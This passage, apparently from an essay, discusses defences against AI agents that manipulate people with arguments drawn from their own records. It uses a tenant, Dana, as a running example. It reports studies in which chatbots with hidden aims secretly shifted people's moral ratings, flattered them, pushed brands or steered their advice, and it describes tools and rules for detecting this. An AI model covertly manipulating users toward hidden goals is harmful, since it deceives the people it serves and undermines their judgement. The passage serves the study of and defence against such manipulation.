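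A lesson about consistency traps could use an equally mild example. Suppose a shop tells a customer that she bought running shoes last year, so she evidently cares about her health and can't consistently refuse a £40 pair of insoles. Most people would spot the flaw, and might then recognise the same pattern in an argument about their rent. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* cites a 2010 meta-analysis which found that resistance carries over to arguments the training didn't cover, but nobody has tried this kind of training with consistency traps.

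In the closest test with AI, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 274 Americans to either a 15-minute tutorial in which they played the part of a language model in training or a video about the history of AI. An AI then tried to get each person to donate to a charity, hand over money for no stated reason, or book a particular hotel.

The odds of giving in were 42% lower after the tutorial, though the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from 4% to 65%. Participants also knew they wouldn't lose real money, so they had little reason to guard it.

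### An assistant on the target's side

Dana might not remember a lesson or a warning when she needs it, but other software could check the agent's arguments as they arrive. Smith and colleagues' tool, DISARM, names the manipulative tactic in a message, highlights the words that use it and explains what hidden aim it might serve. They tested it on 488 people who had asked a chatbot for advice without knowing it was pursuing a harmful goal. People who used the tool moved 78% less towards that goal than people who didn't.

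*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) measured what people chose. Participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them or pushed a brand. They followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without help, and 53.7% when a cartoon dog warned them as the manipulation occurred. Asking them to write a reply to each warning seemed to help less, and explaining the tactics beforehand had no significant effect. However, the experiment had only 150 people across five groups, so it could easily have missed a useful effect.

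Poonsiriwong and colleagues also invited people to flag manipulative messages themselves, and 80% never flagged one. The dog's warnings changed what people chose without making them noticeably more aware of the manipulation. A defence may therefore work even if its user can't explain what was wrong with the argument.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that people always notice. Fifty-three people, mostly in their early twenties, rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and others with a neutral chatbot. When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale. Two weeks later, it was 6.8 among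 the 47 participants who returned. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

Teng and colleagues found that people rated both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and concluded that people were unaware of the chatbot's intent. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because people can notice that someone is trying to change their mind and still like them.

The size of the change is also uncertain. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but unusually high or low ratings tend to drift towards the middle on their own. Teng and colleagues say further checks ruled out this drift as the cause, but the sample was small and came from one university in Hong Kong. The results justify a larger test of undetected influence.

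An assistant that detects manipulative tactics can't measure how much they have affected someone. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, which could be harmful or benign. The researchers scored every conversation with existing methods for detecting manipulation and compared the scores with how much people's beliefs had changed. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the change, and the correlation was weak (0.14).

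They then gave four language models the conversations and people's starting beliefs, and asked the models to predict people's final beliefs. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so at best the predictions accounted for about a fifth of the variation between people (0.46² ≈ 0.21). Typical errors were around 20 points on a 100-point scale. Adding each person's demographics and personality scores clearly helped only one of the four models.

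A persuader would have the same trouble predicting who will give in, at least from that kind of profile, which leaves out what people have done. An assistant could still usefully tell Dana that the agent has inferred a principle from a single payment, but it shouldn't claim that the agent has moved her opinion by 12 points.

To check whether a quotation is complete, the assistant would also need access to Dana's old messages, which would create another store of records that someone could misuse. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used an openly available model partly so that a later version could run on the user's own device. An assistant can also do harm when it is wrong, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which faulty monitors steered people away from accurate information.

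### What a regulator could require

Data-protection law gives Dana some rights over the records, but most of those rights take too long to use during a live argument. A regulator could require a business's agent to state, before it argues from a person's history, who it works for, what it is trying to obtain, and which records it searched. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures of intent should be binding and open to audit, because a company could otherwise misstate its aims.

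Disclosure would hurt honest businesses. Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, even though the chatbot and its arguments were the same. Dana might likewise think worse of a landlord who admits to searching her posts, which seems fair, but she might also think worse of one who only looked up her payments. People also stop noticing warnings they see all the time, so the rule should apply only when an agent uses someone's past to argue for a concession.

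To find out whether an agent is harmful, an auditor would do better to test it on volunteers, in a trial like the one with the £10 fee, than to count the manipulative phrases in its messages, because such counts were weakly related to changes in belief. Trials would cost much more than scanning transcripts, so a regulator could probably run them only for widely used systems.

### Do these defences teach people to dodge criticism?

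Defences against consistency traps may do more harm than good if they also make people better at escaping fair criticism. People already say "You took that out of context", "I've changed my mind" and "I'll get back to you" when someone has caught them out. For example, a landlord who broke a written promise to mend the boiler by Friday could use all three replies when the tenant complains.

Some evidence suggests that warning people about an AI's bias can make them resist accurate information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most economists reject, including some about rent control. The model was instructed to stay truthful, and it persuaded many of them. But people who first read a strong warning that the model was biased against their party changed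 their beliefs 28% less, and they wrote more and argued more.

Fan and colleagues accept that their tutorial built general resistance, because it made people less likely both to give to charity and to pay the AI that gave no reason for wanting money. Those who did pay gave more to the charity and less to that AI than payers in the control group did. This may be a sign of better judgement, but the comparison leaves out everyone who refused.

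Orchinik and Rand found that their warning didn't significantly lower people's trust in AI, but they didn't test how it affected helpful persuasion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 inoculation experiments, with 37,075 participants, which found that inoculation made people better at telling reliable from unreliable content without making them more distrustful in general.

Researchers could test whether a defence makes people more discerning or only more stubborn by trying it against both fair and unfair arguments from people's records. Suppose that without any defence, people give in to 60% of the fair arguments and 40% of the unfair ones. If a warning lowers those figures to 40% and 20%, the gap is still 20 points, so the warning has only made people more stubborn. If showing the full record lowers them to 58% and 20%, the gap grows to 38 points, so people have become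 more discerning. The DISARM trial couldn't have shown this difference, because every participant talked to a chatbot with a harmful goal.

Dana's reply should do fairly well by this standard, because most of it also helps an honest critic. A tenant who asks to see the landlord's whole message about the boiler will find his promise and the date. Returning to the question in dispute doesn't help the landlord either, since the question is why there is no hot water.

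"I've changed my mind" is easier to abuse. A justified retraction can be told from an evasion by asking the person to state their new position as a rule, then applying it to a case where it works against them. Dana's new rule is that rent should follow what similar flats cost. If similar flats cost £1,350 and she would accept £1,308, she has replaced one view with another, but if she would only look for a different reason to refuse, she is evading.

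After voting themselves a 48% raise, the Calgary aldermen could have said that they had changed their minds about wages and inflation. But their new view would have made the striking workers' much smaller raise too low as well, so the aldermen should have offered to reopen it. If they refused, they had dropped their old rule only for themselves.

A person who changes position must also deal with the consequences for anyone who relied on the old one. The landlord made a promise, and his tenant may have turned down a plumber because of it. This is true even if the landlord has sincerely decided that boilers are the tenant's responsibility and is willing to live by that rule in his own home.

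The test depends on an honest answer to a hypothetical question, so anyone willing to lie can pass it. It is more reliable when people use it on themselves, or when a real case comes along. Answering would also commit Dana to a position. If she says she would pay the market rate whatever it was, the agent can fairly quote that next year, provided it quotes the whole sentence and presents the new figures.
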